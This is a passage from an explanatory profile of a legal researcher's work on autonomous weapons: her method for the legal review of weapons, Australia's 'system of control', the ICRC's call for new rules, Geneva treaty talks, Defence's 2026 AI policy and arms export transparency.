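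Those projects range from self-navigating aircraft to what Liivoja calls "the pointy end of weapons systems" in the University of Queensland's *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems*. The researchers therefore depended partly on an organisation that wants such systems built and trusted. Liivoja said at the launch that machines may be more reliable than people in some high-risk circumstances, and that the research would look at how autonomy could improve compliance with the law. Readers have some reason to watch for optimism in the group's work, although Sanders has used her post to point out gaps in Australian policy.

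Her own brief was export controls, the arms trade and sanctions as they apply to autonomous military technology, but she has published more on whether autonomous weapons are lawful. She has also written about joining soldiers to machines and about the military use of biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans.

### The podcast

Sanders edits and produces the *Law and the Future of War* podcast with Simon McKenzie, who researched the law on uncrewed vessels, among other topics, for the group. The university's law school published the podcast until July 2024, and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, of which Sanders is a director, has published it since. It has reached 95 episodes, according to the institute's podcast page.

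The series consists of conversations with experts in law, technology or military affairs. Copeland appeared in *Legal review of autonomous weapons*. Another episode, *Regulation of novel technology*, featured Simon Ng and Clare East of Trusted Autonomous Systems, the centre that had supported the research. Craig Jones, a critic of military lawyers, was also a guest.

### Six questions for reviewing an autonomous weapon

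Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful, but it doesn't prescribe a method. In their 2020 article, Sanders and Copeland argued that the usual method would not be enough for autonomous weapons, because it assumes that a human operator will obey the law. They proposed six questions for reviewers.

A state may review an ordinary weapon just once, near the end of the purchase. For the weapons they studied, Sanders and Copeland wanted lawyers involved from the design stage and throughout service. A small change in how the military uses a weapon might need only a review in the field, while adding machine learning might need one at the strategic level of government. A weapon that learns could also change its own behaviour after lawyers have approved it.

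Reviewers must then decide which components to examine. The ADF and the manufacturer BAE Systems were testing M113 armoured carriers that could operate with or without a crew. Lawyers reviewing such a vehicle would concentrate on components that both let the weapon act by itself and perform tasks the law regulates, such as recognising a target. The engine and radios would matter only if they affected how the weapon worked without a human.

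The third question is how to assess the artificial intelligence. In an ordinary review, reviewers identify the weapon and its expected use, check for specific bans, apply the general bans on needless suffering and indiscriminate weapons, and consider any other law or policy. Sanders and Copeland keep all four steps but add an examination of each function that involves the law of armed conflict. They cite a proposal by Copeland and Reynolds to inspect the code first, then test the system in simulation and finally in physical trials. If the system fails, engineers can improve it, or the state can require a human to make the decision instead.

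Next, reviewers have to work out which legal rules will apply to the weapon's use. For the heavy machine gun that defends itself without an operator, these include duties a soldier would otherwise carry out, such as sparing civilians and anyone who surrenders. The article suggests a matrix for this, with a row for each task. The row for telling a civilian object from a military one might record the light, the distance and whether the setting was open ground or a city.

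The fifth question is how well the machine must perform. A state could hold it to the "reasonable belief" expected of people, or demand more as a matter of policy. Sanders and Copeland leave that choice to the state and give no figure. Testing can measure how often a system identifies tanks correctly, but someone still has to decide whether a rate of, say, 97 times in 100 is good enough.

Finally, reviewers recommend which functions to prohibit or restrict. The imaginary drone whose range drops from 300 metres to 30 in smoke could still attack from the longer distance in clear air, but the drone or its operator would have to notice if smoke drifted in. The article says some control mechanism must handle such changes but doesn't specify one.

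The method also relies on each state to judge its own weapons honestly. Governments seldom publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them. Sanders and Copeland acknowledged that few states had much practice reviewing weapons and none had a standard method to follow.

### Finding out what other states do

Much of her later research addressed that lack of shared practice. In 2022 she, Copeland and Liivoja published "The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems" in the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law*, on the wider question of how far legal reviews can answer objections to these weapons. She used the title of a talk in Pune, India, that year to call for legal considerations to be "built in, not bolted on".

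Sanders then compiled two reports with Liivoja and Rosie Cavdarski in 2023 on what governments had told the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons about their legal reviews. She also co-wrote the reports of two expert meetings in Sydney, on 28–30 March 2023 and 16–18 April 2024. Both reports appear in the University of Queensland's *Research Papers*.

The Australian Government convened a third meeting in Geneva in March 2025 with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. Government experts spent the first day describing how their countries review weapons, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The meeting was a practical way to spread good methods, but attendance was voluntary, so a state that does no reviews could stay away.

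In 2025 Sanders, Copeland and Philip Sammons published a chapter on the legal review of autonomous swarms in the book *Thinking Swarms*. The 2020 method is hard to apply to swarms. Lawyers can check how one drone recognises a target, but a hundred drones that share data and divide up tasks may behave in ways that no single drone would, so reviewers would have to test the group as well as its members. Copeland has also written an article on legal reviews for a special issue of the *Australian Army Journal* edited by Assaad, Dorsey and Renic.

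### Her assessment of the "system of control"

Legal review is one stage in the "system of control" that Australia presented to the UN expert group in 2019. Under this system, people control a weapon at many points between its design and its retirement. Sanders assessed the idea in April 2024, in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*.

She used the example of a soldier's rifle to explain that the decision to pull the trigger is only the last of several controls on a weapon. Before the soldier fires, the government has decided to buy the rifle, testers have confirmed that it works, lawyers have checked that it is legal and instructors have taught the soldier to use it. Orders then limit when the soldier may shoot.

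Australia's scheme has nine stages. It starts with the government's strategic priorities and moves through testing and legal review before a weapon enters service. Rules of engagement and targeting directives govern the weapon's use in operations, and lessons from evaluations after each action inform the other stages. The whole process can take decades.

Sanders concluded that a fully autonomous system could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it, provided that people had made suitable design choices and set suitable limits beforehand. One such limit would block strikes whose proportionality the system can't judge.

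She thought Australia had not yet done the work this would require. Testers can measure how often a bullet hits a target at a given range. For an autonomous weapon, they would also need to know how accurately the software must interpret sensor data, and how reliably it must call off an attack when something else enters the area the weapon would damage. Australia had not set those standards or decided which legal rules depend so much on context that a person must apply them at the time.

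Sanders also warned that, with so many stages, the people at each one may assume that somebody else has dealt with the law, and that people tend to trust machines too readily. She saw a further danger that a government could easily adopt the scheme and change nothing, because it mostly describes what modern militaries already do when they buy and use weapons. She called it "a useful scaffold" and said that Australia now had to supply the missing details.

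### The case for new limits

The ICRC wants states to agree on new binding rules for autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has recommended banning those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and any that target people. It would allow others under strict limits on, for instance, the type of target and where and how long they operate. In December 2026 its blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, which urges states to return to the idea of banning anti-personnel systems.

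The two positions overlap more than they seem to. For example, a ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles could pass both Sanders's test and the ICRC's. They differ most clearly over weapons that attack people. For Sanders, the legal question is whether a strike complies with the law of armed conflict, and human judgment can come early in the process. The ICRC also has an ethical objection to letting a machine decide who dies, however well it performs in tests. Sanders treats that objection as a separate question, though she thinks the system of control could help to address it.

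Sanders doesn't argue against a treaty in her articles on legal review and the system of control, and states would need something like the reviews she describes to check that their weapons complied with one. But a national review binds only the country that conducts it, and a country that reviews its weapons strictly may face an enemy that doesn't. A treaty could set a common minimum for the states that joined.

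By the middle of a November 2026 conference in Geneva, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference brought together the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. The treaty has 128 parties, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). They decide by consensus, so a few governments can delay the rest. Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status.

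Australia has favoured a looser approach. According to The Cove, it did not join 42 states that issued a joint statement in September 2025 supporting "meaningful human control". It has also co-sponsored working papers with the United States and Britain. Without a treaty, existing law and national reviews remain the main checks on Australia's own autonomous weapons.

### What Defence has published since

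When Sanders wrote her 2024 assessment, Australia had not published its principles for responsible military AI. It did so in March 2026, in the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). The policy requires lawful use, controls in proportion to the risk and adherence to five principles:

- An identifiable official must be accountable for outcomes.
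- Designers must make it possible to detect and reduce unintended bias and harm.
- People must be able to trace how a system's inputs lead to its outputs.
- Defence must consider the effects on humans.
- Systems must be reliable and secure, with plans for failure.

The policy partly addresses her concern about diffused responsibility. One "Accountable Officer" answers for the system at each stage of its life. When the job passes to someone else, the officers must document the handover and explain the system's risks and limits. Everyone involved also stays accountable for their own contribution. After an unlawful strike, investigators would at least have a record of who was accountable at each stage, although they might still struggle to decide whose mistake had caused it.

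The policy's approach to legal review is close to what Sanders and Copeland proposed in 2020. Staff who study, develop or buy AI for a weapon must seek legal advice as early as possible, and the lawyers may find that reviews are needed at several stages.

The standards she asked for are still missing. Under the policy, systems are expected to "perform reliably against well-defined use cases", but it doesn't set a level of reliability or list decisions that only a person may make. The Accountable Officer chooses how humans will control a system, with options ranging from direct human oversight to machines working with other machines. According to an article in The Cove, the policy is right in principle but gives commanders no operational standard, and work on more detailed doctrine continues.

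Sanders took some part in the public debate that preceded the policy. In 2024, she and five colleagues made a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into Defence's 2022–23 annual report. The policy cites that inquiry as having considered AI and autonomous weapons, but it doesn't credit any submission.

### Arms exports

A legal review covers a weapon that a country intends to use itself. Export controls apply when the country lets a company sell the weapon to someone else, who may use it differently. In Australia, exporters need a permit for weapons and many kinds of military technology. The rules can cover a researcher who emails controlled technical data overseas as well as a firm that ships a missile.

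Autonomous technology is hard to control in this way because much of it also has civilian uses. Liivoja gives the example of Ukrainian forces adapting drones like those sold in electronics shops. Sanders examined the Australian rules in a 2024 article, "Australia's defense export control regime and critical technologies", in the *Journal of Strategic Trade Control*. In 2023, she, Liivoja and Brendan Walker-Munro wrote about how to prepare universities for AUKUS, Australia's defence technology partnership with Britain and the United States. She also spoke to barristers that year about multinational sanctions.

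Her most pointed public criticism came in an article in *The Conversation* on 24 November 2023, during the war in Gaza. According to its headline, Australians know "very little" about their country's weapons exports. The government releases some totals but doesn't publish what each permit covers, so the public can't tell whether exports approved for a country at war were weapon parts, body armour or software. Governments have reasons for some secrecy, such as protecting commercial information and a buyer's security, but secrecy also makes it difficult for outsiders to check whether Australia is following its own rules.

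### Her current posts

Sanders's University of Queensland profile still lists her as a Senior Research Fellow, but it is probably out of date. It describes the podcast as the university's, which has not been true since July 2024. It also leaves out her adjunct associate professorship and her fellowship at the university's Asia-Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect. The centre's description of her research has moved away from technology and towards how states stop, prevent and punish breaches of the law of armed conflict.

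She also teaches at ANU and holds an adjunct post at Adelaide. According to the ANU National Security College, she is a member of Deakin University's Centre for Protection of Civilians. She is a director of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security and of the Justice and Accountability Network Australia. She has also been an expert consultant to the United Nations on the conventional weapons treaty and new weapons technology.

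The latest version of her University of Queensland publication list runs to 2026, which suggests she is still publishing, but no work from that year appears in her other biographies.
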